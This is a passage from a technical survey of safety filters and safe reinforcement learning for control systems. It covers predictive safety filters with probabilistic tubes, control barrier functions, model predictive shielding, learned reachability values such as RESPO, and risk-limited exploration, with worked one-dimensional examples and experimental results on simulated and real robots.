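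When no N-step plan exists, the filter looks for a plan with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on until the state reaches the terminal set. Because it replans with a shorter horizon instead of replaying the last plan, the filter can keep following the learner's actions where possible.

Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that, with at least the chosen probability, a system using this filter never violates a constraint during the whole run. The proof requires the error bound to change slowly enough from one state to the next and the permitted error to be small enough. It shows that suitable values exist, but they are hard to compute, so the researchers chose the settings for their experiments by trial and checked them on systems drawn from the parameter distribution.

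In one experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing up to 180° without passing 190°. Without a filter, the learner seriously violated this limit. With a filter based on only 10 data points, all taken near the hanging position, the pendulum moved cautiously. After the researchers refined the model with 18,000 data points, the filtered learner completed the swing-up. The margins were large. By the formula above, εᵢ reaches 0.99 at the last of the plan's 50 steps, so a full-length plan had to end with the pendulum hanging almost still.

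In the other experiment, a simulated quadrotor learned to approach a landing position 0.2 m above the ground. The model came from 60 seconds of flight data at a safe height, and every full-length plan had to climb back to at least 1.5 m, where a simple controller could take over. Over 240 learning episodes, the unfiltered quadrotor touched the ground many times, while the filtered one satisfied every constraint. The filter never had to intervene on the best trajectory the learner found.

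### Model error and noise in separate sets

Real machines face random noise as well as model error, and noise often has no firm upper limit. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, handled both by combining chance constraints, a tube and a terminal set in one filter. They write the system as

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w_θ(x(k), u(k)) + w_s(k)

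where w_θ is the model error and w_s is noise with a known distribution. The requirement is a per-step guarantee for the states and another for the inputs:

Pr( x(k) ∈ X ) ≥ p_x and Pr( u(k) ∈ U ) ≥ p_u for each k

The filter uses the tube controller u = v + K(x − z), and the planned state starts at the real one. The error e = x − z therefore starts at zero and follows

e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w_θ(k) + w_s(k)

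This equation is linear, so the error is the sum of e_m, caused by model error, and e_s, caused by noise. The two parts need different treatment.

Model error can act in the same direction at every step, so averaging over it would be unsafe. The designer uses data to find a set W_θ that contains the model error at every state, input and time with probability at least p_θ. A robust calculation then gives a set E that e_m never leaves as long as the model error stays in W_θ.

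For the noise, the designer computes a *probabilistic reachable set* R_s, which contains e_s with probability at least p_s at each step. If the noise is Gaussian, this is the ellipsoid

R_s = { e : eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ χ²(p_s) }

where Σ is the covariance at which e_s settles and χ²(p_s) comes from a standard statistical table. If the designer knows only the covariance of the noise, Chebyshev's inequality gives a set that is valid for any distribution. The price is a wider tube. In one dimension at 95%, its radius is 4.47 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

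The tube is the sum of the two sets, R = E ⊕ R_s, which contains every e_m + e_s with e_m in E and e_s in R_s. It contains the total error at each step with probability at least

p_θ · p_s

The two probabilities multiply because they concern independent events. Whether W_θ is correct depends on the true dynamics, which don't change during the run, and the noise is independent of those dynamics.

An example is the one-dimensional system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k) with K = −0.5. Here w is the sum of a model error, which is at most 0.05 with probability 99%, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The radius of E solves r = 0.5r + 0.05, so it is 0.1. For a total probability of 95%, p_s must be 0.95/0.99, or about 96%, which corresponds to 2.05 standard deviations of e_s, or 0.118. The tube's radius is therefore about 0.1 + 0.118 = 0.218.

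The permitted 5% combines two kinds of risk. The model-error bound has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the machine may violate its constraints at a large share of the steps. If the bound is right, the chance of a violation is at most about 4% at each step. The designer can divide the total between p_θ and p_s. A high p_θ is safer when many copies of a machine share the same model, because a wrong bound would affect them all.

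To find W_θ, Wabersich and colleagues fit the matrices A and B by Bayesian linear regression, which also gives a region of plausible alternatives. They then take the largest difference between the average model and any plausible one. For linear models this difference grows without limit as the state grows, so they compute it over a region somewhat larger than the constraint set and assume that the bound also holds outside that region. The proof needs this assumption because unbounded noise can carry the state anywhere.

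### The main theorem

The filter solves the following problem at every step:

minimise ‖u_L − v₀ − K(x(k) − z₀)‖ subject to

- z₀ = z(k), the state that the previous plan predicted for this moment
- zᵢ₊₁ = Azᵢ + Bvᵢ
- zᵢ + e ∈ X for every e in the tube R_x, which has probability p_x
- vᵢ + Ke ∈ U for every e in the tube R_u, which has probability p_u
- z_N ∈ Z_f, a terminal set for the planned state.

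The conditions with R_x and R_u are the tightened constraints. The terminal set must also satisfy them and be invariant under the planned dynamics. Because these dynamics contain no noise, a single resting point is enough. The planned state can stay there forever while the real state fluctuates around it.

The theorem states that if this problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, and both chance constraints hold at every step, whatever the learner proposes. The proof has three parts:

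1. The planned input cancels out of the error equation, so replanning cannot push the error out of the tube. At each step the error is in R_x with probability at least p_x and in R_u with probability at least p_u.
2. The planned state moves exactly as predicted. The rest of the old plan, extended by one step of the backup controller, is therefore a valid new plan.
3. The planned state always satisfies the tightened constraints. Whenever the error is in R_x, the real state satisfies the original ones, and the same holds for the inputs and R_u.

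Under the theorem, the controller may occasionally exceed an input limit. That is reasonable for a limit meant to reduce wear, but not for a motor's maximum torque.

### The filter in one dimension

In the one-dimensional example, the constraints are |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5. Suppose the terminal set is {0} and the real and planned states are both 0.6, so the error is zero and the feedback adds nothing. If the learner proposes +0.3, the filter looks for the permitted v₀ closest to 0.3.

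With gusts of at most 0.1, the tube limits the plan to |z| ≤ 0.8 and |v| ≤ 0.4. With a horizon of three, two steps remain after the first, which is enough to bring z from 0.8 to zero. The filter therefore returns +0.2, with the plan z = 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0. With a horizon of two, only one step remains, so z₁ can be at most 0.4.

| Tube | Horizon | Largest permitted z₁ | Input the filter returns |
|---|---|---|---|
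| Bounded noise | 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Bounded noise | 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 95%, Gaussian noise | 3 | 0.887 | about +0.287 |

With the shorter horizon, the filter reverses the learner's action, although the danger is the same. If the gusts are bounded, none of these corrections is necessary, because the proposed action takes the state to 1.0 at most, and the recursion of Bertsekas and Rhodes shows that every allowed state of this system is safe. The filter intervenes because its tube, horizon and terminal set describe only part of the true safe set.

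### Why the plan does not restart from the measured state

The first linear version of the filter would have passed the proposed input of +0.3 unchanged. Its optimiser can start the plan at z₀ = 0.4, which is within the tube radius of 0.2 from the current state, and choose v₀ = 0.4. The feedback adds −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the total is +0.3. The probabilistic version removes this freedom for two reasons.

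With unbounded noise, a free starting point can leave the filter without any plan. Suppose the planned state is at the 95% tube's limit of 0.887 and a strong gust has pushed the real state to 1.05. A new starting point would have to lie within 0.113 of 1.05, so it would be at least 0.937, which is outside the limit. If the plan continues from 0.887, it remains valid, and the feedback adds about −0.08 to bring the state back. The state violates the constraint for now, as the chance constraint sometimes permits, but the filter still has an input to apply. Continuing the old plan this way keeps the planning problem feasible however large the gust is. Many other stochastic predictive controllers need a separate recovery procedure for such cases.

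The second reason concerns the probability, because the calculation of R_s assumes an error that starts at zero and then follows its own equation. If the optimiser could choose a new starting point based on each gust, it would also be choosing the error, and the error's distribution would no longer match the one used in the calculation.

The 95% therefore describes the risk at each step as seen from the start of the run, and the risk in a particular situation can be much higher. Suppose the planned state is 0.887, the real state is 0.98 and the learner proposes an action that would keep the state near the limit of 1. The filter can keep the planned state where it is, and the feedback then moves the expected real state to about 0.934. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the chance of exceeding the limit at the next step is about 9%.

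### Terminal sets that grow from past plans

The terminal set {0} caused the reversal at a horizon of two. Wabersich and colleagues enlarge the terminal set with plans that the filter has already computed. Every planned state in a successful plan has a known safe continuation, so it can join the terminal set. If the planning problem is convex, so can any weighted average of such states, because the same average of their plans is also a valid plan. The new terminal set is

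Z_f(k) = co( all planned states up to step k ) ∪ Z_f

where co denotes the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the points.

In the one-dimensional example, the three-step plan passes through 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the terminal set grows from {0} to every state between 0 and 0.8. With this set, the filter returns +0.2 at a horizon of two as well. In the spring example, Wabersich and Zeilinger used a horizon of ten steps, and after 115 time steps the terminal set covered a large part of the state space.

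This growth needs no new knowledge of the dynamics, and it addresses a limitation of SafeMPC, whose terminal set never changes. However, the stored plans follow particular matrices A and B. If engineers replace these matrices with new estimates, the stored plans no longer satisfy the dynamics used for planning, and the engineers must rebuild the set.

### A simulated car on a narrow road

Wabersich and colleagues tested the probabilistic filter on a simulated car that learned to follow a winding path without straying more than 1 m from the centre of the road. The car had six state variables, including its steering angle and acceleration. The filter acted every 0.1 seconds and planned 30 steps, or three seconds, ahead. Each plan had to end with the car at the centre of the road, pointing straight ahead and neither steering nor accelerating.

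The researchers computed the model and a 98% tube from 30 seconds of driving data. The tube reduced the lateral limit for the planned path from 1 m to 0.87 m. It took up much more of the acceleration range, lowering the upper limit from 2 m/s² to 0.44 m/s². Tubes from longer recordings were narrower.

The learner adjusted a simple steering and acceleration rule by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next one. Without the filter, the car left the road in many of the first 30 episodes. With the filter, it stayed on the road in all 30, and the filter intervened much less by the end than at the start. Over 100 repetitions, the filtered learner improved slightly more slowly than the unfiltered one and ended with a slightly higher average cost. The comparison favoured the unfiltered learner, because it could lower its cost by leaving the road.

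The result supports the method but provides little evidence on whether 98% is the right figure. A filter that allowed the full 2% violation rate would have let the car violate a constraint at about 36 of the 1,800 steps (30 episodes of 60 steps). The tube calculation also assumes linear dynamics, but a car's steering is nonlinear, so there is no proof that the tube covered the whole model error.

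### Barrier functions and shields

Two other kinds of filter divide the work differently between the design stage and operation. A *control barrier function* b(x) describes a safe region directly, as the states with b(x) ≥ 0. Its filter applies the input closest to the proposal that satisfies

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. The condition limits how fast b can fall. The next value of b is at least b(x) − α(b(x)), which is never negative, so the state cannot leave the region.

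In the one-dimensional example without noise, b(x) = 1 − |x| is a barrier function, and its value at x = 0.6 is 0.4. With α(r) = r/2, the next value of b must be at least 0.2, so the filter reduces the proposed +0.3 to +0.2. With α(r) = r, the state may reach the limit in one step, so the filter leaves the proposed +0.3 unchanged.

The filter checks only one step ahead, so it usually needs much less computation than a predictive filter. But the barrier function has to account for everything that could happen later. For the car approaching a wall, the distance d is not a valid barrier function because no input can keep d positive when the car is 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The function d − v²/12 is valid, but finding it requires knowing the safe set. For nonlinear systems, a valid function is generally hard to find, and those that designers find often cover only part of the safe set.

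Noise causes a further difficulty because a robust barrier condition must hold for every possible disturbance. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that this condition is impossible to meet when noise is unbounded and overly cautious when the designer has only a loose bound. Probabilistic barrier functions instead bound the chance of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps.

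A *shield* either accepts the learner's action or replaces it. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), the work that introduced shields to reinforcement learning set two rules: a shield must always be correct by its own definition of safety, and it must interfere as little as possible. *Model predictive shielding*, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes, applies these rules with a fixed backup policy:

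1. Predict the state to which the learner's action would lead.
2. Simulate the backup policy for N steps from that state.
3. If the simulation reaches an invariant set without violating a constraint, apply the learner's action. Otherwise apply the backup policy's action.

The computation grows linearly with N, and there is no optimiser that could fail to find a solution. However, the shield can return only the proposed action or the backup policy's action. Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example with bounded gusts, the shield enforces the same tightened limits and the backup policy moves towards zero by up to 0.4 per step. The proposed +0.3 leads to 0.9, outside the limit of 0.8, so the shield applies −0.4, whereas the predictive filter would have applied +0.2.

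The basic shield also assumes an exact model and no noise. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to random dynamics. Its backup controller first steers the system to an equilibrium point, such as a balanced position, and then uses linear feedback to hold it there. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the performance loss by planning a return to safety that also earns a high reward.

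The table extends a comparison by Schoellig and colleagues, who regard model predictive shielding as a variant of the predictive filter that uses simulation instead of optimisation.

| Method | Computed in advance | Computed at each step | Response to an uncertifiable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Value function on a grid | Value at the current state | Safest input against the worst disturbance |
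| Control barrier function | A function b that describes a safe region | One-step optimisation | Closest input that satisfies the barrier condition |
| Predictive safety filter | Tube, small terminal set, backup controller | N-step optimisation | Closest input that begins a safe plan |
| Model predictive shielding | Backup policy, small invariant set | N-step simulation | Backup policy's input |

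For systems with only a few state variables, reachability is the best choice because it finds nearly the whole safe set and takes little computation to use once the grid is complete. For larger systems, a predictive filter is the most flexible option if the computer can solve the planning problem in time. A shield suits a machine that has less computing power but has a backup policy that works from many states.

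### Narrower tubes during operation

The predictive filters above intervene more than necessary when their tubes are too wide. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, narrow the tube by updating the model at every step. They assume linear dynamics with bounded noise and unknown parameters in a known set. After each measurement, the filter discards the parameter values that could not have produced it.

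For example, let x(k+1) = x(k) + θu(k) + w(k), with θ between 0.8 and 1.2 and |w| ≤ 0.1. If an input of 0.5 moves the state by 0.55, then 0.5θ must lie between 0.45 and 0.65, so θ is at least 0.9. An input of 0.1 might not have narrowed the range of θ, because plausible values of θ would change the state by such similar amounts that the noise could hide the difference.

The set of plausible values can only shrink, so a state that the filter once certified as safe remains certified. Bayesian confidence regions don't have this property automatically, because new data can also move them. Didier and colleagues tested the method on simulated chains of masses and springs with up to 16 state variables, far too many for a grid-based method.

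In the earlier filters, the designer chooses the feedback K in advance. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter that optimises K together with the plan at every step, for linear systems with bounded noise. System level synthesis makes this practical by using the system's response to each disturbance as the unknown instead of the feedback. The problem is then still a quadratic programme, but a larger one.

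In the one-dimensional example with bounded gusts, this filter passes the proposed +0.3 at a horizon of three if the terminal set is |x| ≤ 0.2. The tube starts at the measured state with zero width, so its radius is only 0.1 after the first step, and the feedback can keep it there by cancelling each gust at the next step. In simulations by Leeman and colleagues, the filter had a larger safe set than earlier predictive filters and made fewer, milder interventions. They also designed a version for machines that cannot solve the larger problem in time. It computes the safe set and the feedback in advance, so it needs no optimisation during operation, but it is more conservative.

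## 2019 to 2026: learning safety probabilities and safe sets without a model

Predictive filters and shields need a model of the dynamics, and most also need a bound on the model's error. Engineers may have neither for a hand that grips soft fruit or a humanoid with dozens of joints. Another line of work therefore trains the agent to estimate from its own runs how likely each state is to lead to a violation, or how close the system will come to one, much as ordinary reinforcement learning estimates future reward. These methods can work without equations of motion, and they run on systems with too many state variables for grid-based computation.

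Methods without a model lose the ability to rule out a failure before acting. A valid tube contains every possible outcome of an action, even an untried action, whereas an agent without a model has only the outcomes it has seen. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per run. That evidence applies only to the policy used in those runs, and each training update produces a new policy. Neural networks add approximation errors, which most of the proofs below assume are absent.

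### The gradient of a safety probability

*Policy gradient* methods estimate how a small change in a policy's parameters θ would change the expected reward, and then adjust θ in the direction that raises it. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a whole-run chance constraint over an episode of T steps:

maximise E[ total reward ] subject to Pr( x(k) ∈ X for k = 0, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ

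The usual gradient formula covers expected sums, such as total reward. The safety probability is instead the expectation of the all-or-nothing score that Abate and colleagues used, here called G, which is 1 for a safe episode and 0 otherwise. The agent cannot differentiate G, which only jumps between 0 and 1. But the probability p(τ) that the policy produces a particular trajectory τ does change smoothly with θ, so

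∇Pr(safe) = Σ G(τ)·∇p(τ) = E[ G·∇log p(τ) ]

where the sum runs over all trajectories. The logarithm of p(τ) is a sum of terms for the dynamics and terms for the policy's choices. The dynamics do not depend on θ, so their terms vanish:

∇Pr(safe) = E[ G · Σ ∇log π(u(k) | x(k)) ]

Here π(u | x) is the probability that the policy picks input u in state x. The agent can estimate this average from its own episodes, without knowing f.

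The estimate is very noisy, though, because every action in an episode gets the same factor G, whereas the formula for reward credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. A good action therefore contributes nothing if the agent crashes 15 steps later. If an untrained policy has a 90% chance of staying safe at each of 20 steps, only 12% of its episodes are safe throughout, and the other 88% contribute nothing to the estimate.

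Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing G, for the action at step k, with the product of two factors. One indicates whether the episode has been safe so far, and the other is a learned estimate of the probability that it will stay safe. Actions taken before a crash now contribute to the gradient estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of these weights has lower variance than before, but the proof leaves out the ∇log π terms, so they describe the lower variance of the gradient itself as an intuition.

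Better estimators still depend on unsafe episodes for all their information about risk. The ∇log π terms average to zero, so replacing G with G − 1 leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and G − 1 is zero in every safe episode.

### Probability constraints against cumulative limits

A cumulative limit of δ on the expected number of violating steps per episode also enforces this constraint, but it excludes some policies that the probability constraint allows. Suppose δ is 0.05 and a policy leaves the constraint set in 1% of episodes, for ten steps each time. Its violation probability is 1%, below the 5% allowed, but its expected number of violating steps is 0.1, twice the cumulative limit.

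The best reward under the probability constraint, P, is therefore at least as high as the best reward under the cumulative limit, P_c. Chen and colleagues also bound the difference from above:

P_c ≤ P ≤ P_c + λδT/(T + 1)

The multiplier λ is the rate at which reward would rise if the designer loosened the limit on the fraction of violating steps. The upper bound holds because a policy that is safe throughout with probability 1 − δ is in violation for at most a fraction δ of its steps, on average, while the cumulative limit allows a fraction of only δ/(T + 1). Raising the limit from δ/(T + 1) to δ adds δT/(T + 1), and each unit of increase raises reward by at most λ. The proof assumes that the policy class can represent any policy. Neural networks add an error that shrinks as the networks get larger.

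The possible gain shrinks as δ approaches zero, unless λ grows, as it can when safety is hard to achieve. So the probability constraint may offer little extra reward when designers want the strictest safety. Another drawback is that it counts only the first violation in an episode, whereas the cumulative limit counts them all.

The agent maximises reward plus a weight times the safety probability, and adjusts the weight after each episode. With the settings Chen and colleagues used for a 95% requirement, the weight rises by 0.0019 after an unsafe episode and falls by 0.0001 after a safe one, so it settles when one episode in 20 is unsafe. They trained a simulated robot for 250,000 episodes to cross a map with five obstacles, and the probability constraint gave a better trade-off between reward and safety than the cumulative limit. A training run that met the 95% level from the first episode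 would still have included about 12,500 unsafe episodes.

The convergence theorem guarantees only that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies that training produces, is at least 1 − δ in the limit. Early policies can fall far below this level, and so can individual later ones. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy before each change of the weight, but in the experiments the agent made only one update before each change.

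### What discounting makes possible

A safety probability does not measure how close the system comes to a violation. The value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does, but the original method computes it on a grid from known dynamics. In discrete time, with l(s) the margin to the constraint in state s and s′ the state that follows action a, the equation is

V(s) = min{ l(s), max_a V(s′) }

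An agent cannot reliably learn V by applying this equation repeatedly. If a car is parked 4 m from a wall and can stay there, the equation becomes V = min{4, V}. Every number up to 4 satisfies this, so an initial guess of −5 never changes.

In 2018 and 2019 Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues adapted the reachability equation for reinforcement learning. The discounted form is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), max_a V(s′) }

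with γ slightly below 1. For the parked car, the only solution is now V = 4. In general, suppose two estimates of V differ by at most D at any state. After one update they differ by at most γD, because taking a minimum or a maximum never enlarges a difference. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same V from any first guess.

Each update needs only a margin, an action and the next state, which the agent can get from experience. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning can therefore estimate V with little change. A neural network can replace the grid, but the convergence argument no longer applies.

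A short chain of states shows how the equation works and what discounting costs. A cart without brakes rolls through states with margins of 4, 3, 2 and 1 m and then into one with a margin of −1 m, where it stays. All five states are unsafe, and without discounting V is −1 in each. With γ = 0.9, V is still −1 in the last state, and the others follow in reverse order:

- margin 1: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8
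- margin 2: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52
- margin 3: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.52) = −0.168
- margin 4: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−0.168) = 0.249

The first state of the journey has a positive value, so the agent would classify it as safe even though a crash is certain. With γ = 0.99, its value is −0.86, so the agent would correctly classify it as unsafe. If the cart had brakes that could hold it in the first state, the value of that state would be 4 for either γ.

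Discounting can only make the computed safe set too large, because the discounted V is never below the true V. Discounting gives extra weight to the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst margin from now on. A γ closer to 1 reduces this error but slows learning. Shrinking an initial error to 1% of its size takes 44 updates with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99.

### From the worst violation to the chance of one

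*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combined a reward with a learned reachability value, which measures the largest violation that lies ahead of each state. Inside the safe set, the agent maximises reward while keeping this value at zero. Outside the set, where some violation is unavoidable, the agent minimises the largest violation. A second network sets a separate penalty weight for each state.

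Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) raise two objections to this design in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The first is that the largest violation is a weak signal. Suppose one policy leaves the road by 1 m and returns at once, while another leaves it by 1 m and then stays 0.9 m off the road forever. Both have a largest violation of 1 m, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first policy and may never return to the safe set, even when it could.

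Their other objection is that the equation assumes a deterministic system. Suppose the current margin is 1 and the next state has a value of 5 or −1 with equal probability. The average is 2, so the equation gives min{1, 2} = 1 and the state looks safe, although half of all runs from it end in a violation.

Their method, called RESPO, learns the probability φ(s) of at least one violation after state s. This quantity has an exact recursion in a random system. It is 1 if s already violates the constraint, and otherwise it is the average of φ over the possible next states. For stable training they discount it:

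p(s) = max{ 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, γ·p(s′) }

As with the margin, discounting makes the estimate optimistic.

The agent then chooses a policy that minimises, on average over starting states,

(1 − p)·(−R + λC) + p·C

where R is the expected future reward, C is the expected sum of future violations, both discounted, and λ is a penalty weight that rises while violations continue. When p is near 0, the agent pursues reward under a strict penalty. When p is near 1, it only tries to reduce the damage. Because C counts every violation, returning to the road now pays. For deterministic systems, Ganai and colleagues prove that the best policy under their criterion re-enters the safe set whenever some policy can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

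The value of p should describe the safest possible policy, not the current one, which may be reckless. The algorithm approximates this by updating the estimates of R and C fastest, then the policy, then p, and λ slowest. With these speeds, and for a finite number of states and actions, training converges to a locally optimal policy. In practice, p described the current policy when it changed too fast, and λ could grow very large when p changed too slowly. In both cases, the agent was overcautious and earned little reward.

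Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safe learning methods on six simulated tasks, with up to 76 observed variables. In one task, a robot had to press the right buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, fixed hazards and wrong buttons. Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning earned slightly more reward than RESPO on this task but had more than three times as many violations. On a running task, RESPO earned the most reward of the safe methods and had no violations. An expected-cost method with its limit set to zero had few violations on the tasks where they tried it but earned almost no reward.

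In another test, two drones passed through a tunnel one at a time. They had to avoid the walls, keep more than 0.5 m apart and, if possible, stay within 0.8 m of each other for communication. RESPO never hit a wall and usually kept the required distance, while the other methods hit the wall.

These results are strong for systems of this size, but in most tasks violations were low but not zero. The policies also learned by violating constraints during training, and Ganai and colleagues list limiting these violations as an open problem.

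### Growing a safe set by taking measured risks

Some researchers have tried to keep the agent safe while it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) look for all states from which some policy can keep the chance of a violation at or below α. Abate and colleagues had computed such sets from a known model. Huh and Yang's agent instead starts with a baseline policy that is safe in some region, and improves the policy without making any state in that region unsafe.

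It does so by sharing out the unused risk. Suppose α is 0.2, and at the most restrictive state in the region the current policy has a risk of 0.1 and episodes last 50 more steps on average. The spare risk is 0.1, or ε = 0.002 per step. Huh and Yang define

L(s) = risk from s + ε × expected number of remaining steps

which is at most α throughout the region. A new policy is acceptable if the chance of a violation now plus the average of L at the next step never exceeds L(s). Adding up this condition over an episode shows that the new policy's total risk is at most L(s), and hence at most α. The function L plays the role of the Lyapunov function in the work of Berkenkamp and colleagues. Among the acceptable policies, the agent picks the safest, so its safe set can only grow.

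However, the safest policy rarely visits the border of the safe set, where the agent most needs data. Huh and Yang therefore collect data with a second policy, the riskiest one that still meets the condition. For example, in a row of five cells, the first three are known to be safe and the other two are assumed to be fatal. At the third cell, the agent steps right with probability α and left otherwise. If it faces this choice once per episode, its risk is at most α even if the last two cells are fatal. If it repeatedly enters the fourth cell and returns safely, that cell is added to the safe set.

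The guarantee holds only if the estimated risks are exact. Even then, the experiments set α to 0.2, which allows a violation in up to one episode in five. Learning was also slow. On a simulated system whose state was only a position and a velocity, the agent had found on average 44% of the true safe set after 100 million steps, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. The researchers computed the true set from the model by dynamic programming.

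With neural networks on a simulated robot arm, the method wrongly classified 4.1% of states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary method. The best of ten runs found 77.7% of the true set. The agent returned to its safest policy whenever fewer than 80 of its last 100 episodes had been safe, so it could respond only after failures had happened.

### Exploring only where there is room

A rough model allows a firmer guarantee. Okawa, Sasaki and Iwane (2021), in *Automatic Exploration Process Adjustment for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Joint Chance Constraint*, use any standard learning algorithm but control the random noise that it adds to its inputs. The designer supplies a linear approximation of the dynamics and a bound on its error. Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, extend the scheme to systems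 with Gaussian noise of known mean and covariance. At each step the controller does one of three things:

- If the policy's input would leave enough margin at the next step, it applies that input with exploration noise, and limits the noise to what the margin allows.
- If the state is within the constraints but the margin is too small, it applies a conservative input without exploration.
- If the state is outside the constraints, it applies a sequence of inputs that brings the state back within a fixed number of steps, with high probability.

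Take the one-dimensional system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |x| ≤ 1, noise of standard deviation 0.05 and a required probability of 95%. Dividing the permitted 5% between the two limits gives each 2.5%, or 1.96 standard deviations. If the policy aims for x = 0.8, the margin is 0.2, so the total standard deviation can be 0.2/1.96 = 0.102. The system's own noise takes up part of that, which leaves √(0.102² − 0.05²), or about 0.089, for exploration. If the policy aims for 0.9, only 0.010 is left, and if it aims for 0.95, the controller switches to the conservative input. A possible model error of 0.05 would reduce the first figure from 0.089 to 0.058. (The actual rule uses a somewhat stricter probability, to allow for the time the system may need to return after a violation.)

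The resulting guarantee applies at each step from the start of learning, even if the initial policy is unsafe. In simulations of a pendulum and a robot linkage, each with ten runs of 100 episodes, the 2022 version satisfied the constraints with the required frequency at every step, while the 2021 version, which ignores the noise, did not.

The conditions are restrictive, however. The 2021 version assumes that an input of zero keeps any allowed state within the constraints. The 2022 version replaces zero with an input that the designer computes from the rough model, but that input must still exist for every allowed state. In effect, the constraint set must equal the safe set, which is not true for the car approaching a wall. The input must also affect every constrained quantity within one step, and the theory places no limit on its size. Both simulations constrained rotation speeds, which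 a motor changes directly, but a limit on the pendulum's angle would not have met the conditions.

### Limiting the change in risk

Adaptive chance-constrained safeguards dispense with the rough model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, train one network to estimate the risk V_C(x) of a future violation and another to estimate A_C(x, u), the change in that risk if the agent applies input u. The agent may apply u only if

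A_C(x, u) ≤ F( α − V_C(x) )

where F is a concave function with F(q) ≤ q. With F(q) = q and α = 0.2, an agent whose risk is 0.05 may take an action that adds up to 0.15. An agent whose risk is already 0.5 must take one that lowers it by at least 0.3. The condition resembles that of a control barrier function, with a learned probability in place of a hand-made function. When the policy proposes an action that breaks it, an optimiser adjusts the action step by step, using the gradients of the two networks.

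If the estimates are right, the expected risk at the next step is at most α. But an action that satisfies the condition may not exist, and there is no backup controller for that case. Chen and colleagues also concede that, without a model of the dynamics, nobody can guarantee training without failures.

The tests covered four simulated tasks. When a robot arm had to reach a button without hitting an obstacle, the method finished training with a cost rate of 0.0032, compared with 0.05 for the next best method. When a four-legged robot had to stay under a speed limit, a more conservative method had a lower cost rate, 0.002 compared with 0.016, but earned less reward.

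They also ran two of the tasks on real robots, with 50 episodes for each method:

| Method | Arm: success | Arm: collisions per episode | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 86% | 3.6 | 64% | 1.0 |
| Conservative safety critics | 42% | 1.74 | 44% | 0.62 |
| Unrolling safety layer | 56% | 0.88 | 52% | 0.48 |
| Adaptive safeguards | 62% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.28 |

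Both robots had the fewest collisions with the safeguards, but they succeeded less often than with the unconstrained policy. The arm still averaged about one collision per four attempts, which is too many to run it beside a person without other protection.

### Guarantees during training and afterwards

The methods that promise something during training are mostly those that start with more knowledge.

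| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | During training | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-constrained gradients | Which states violate the constraints | None | Whole-episode probability, averaged over policies |
| RESPO | Size of each violation | None | Locally optimal policy, for finite systems |
| Huh and Yang | Baseline policy that is safe somewhere | Whole-episode probability, if the risk estimates are exact | Largest safe set at level α, under the same condition |
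| Okawa and colleagues, 2022 | Linear model, error bounds, noise distribution | Per-step probability | The same |
| Adaptive safeguards | Which states violate the constraints | Expected risk at the next step, if the estimates are exact and a suitable action exists | The same |

A safety guarantee that holds only after convergence is enough if all training takes place in simulation, but the simulator must resemble the machine. An agent that learns on the machine needs protection from the first episode. The scheme of Okawa and colleagues is the only one in the table whose training guarantee doesn't depend on learned risk estimates, and it works only for an unusually permissive class of constraints.

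### Certificates from data and certificates after training

Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees for a safe set or filter built from data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set from which some policy can keep the state inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This relaxes strict invariance, which random noise may make impossible. The risk still accumulates from one N-step period to the next.

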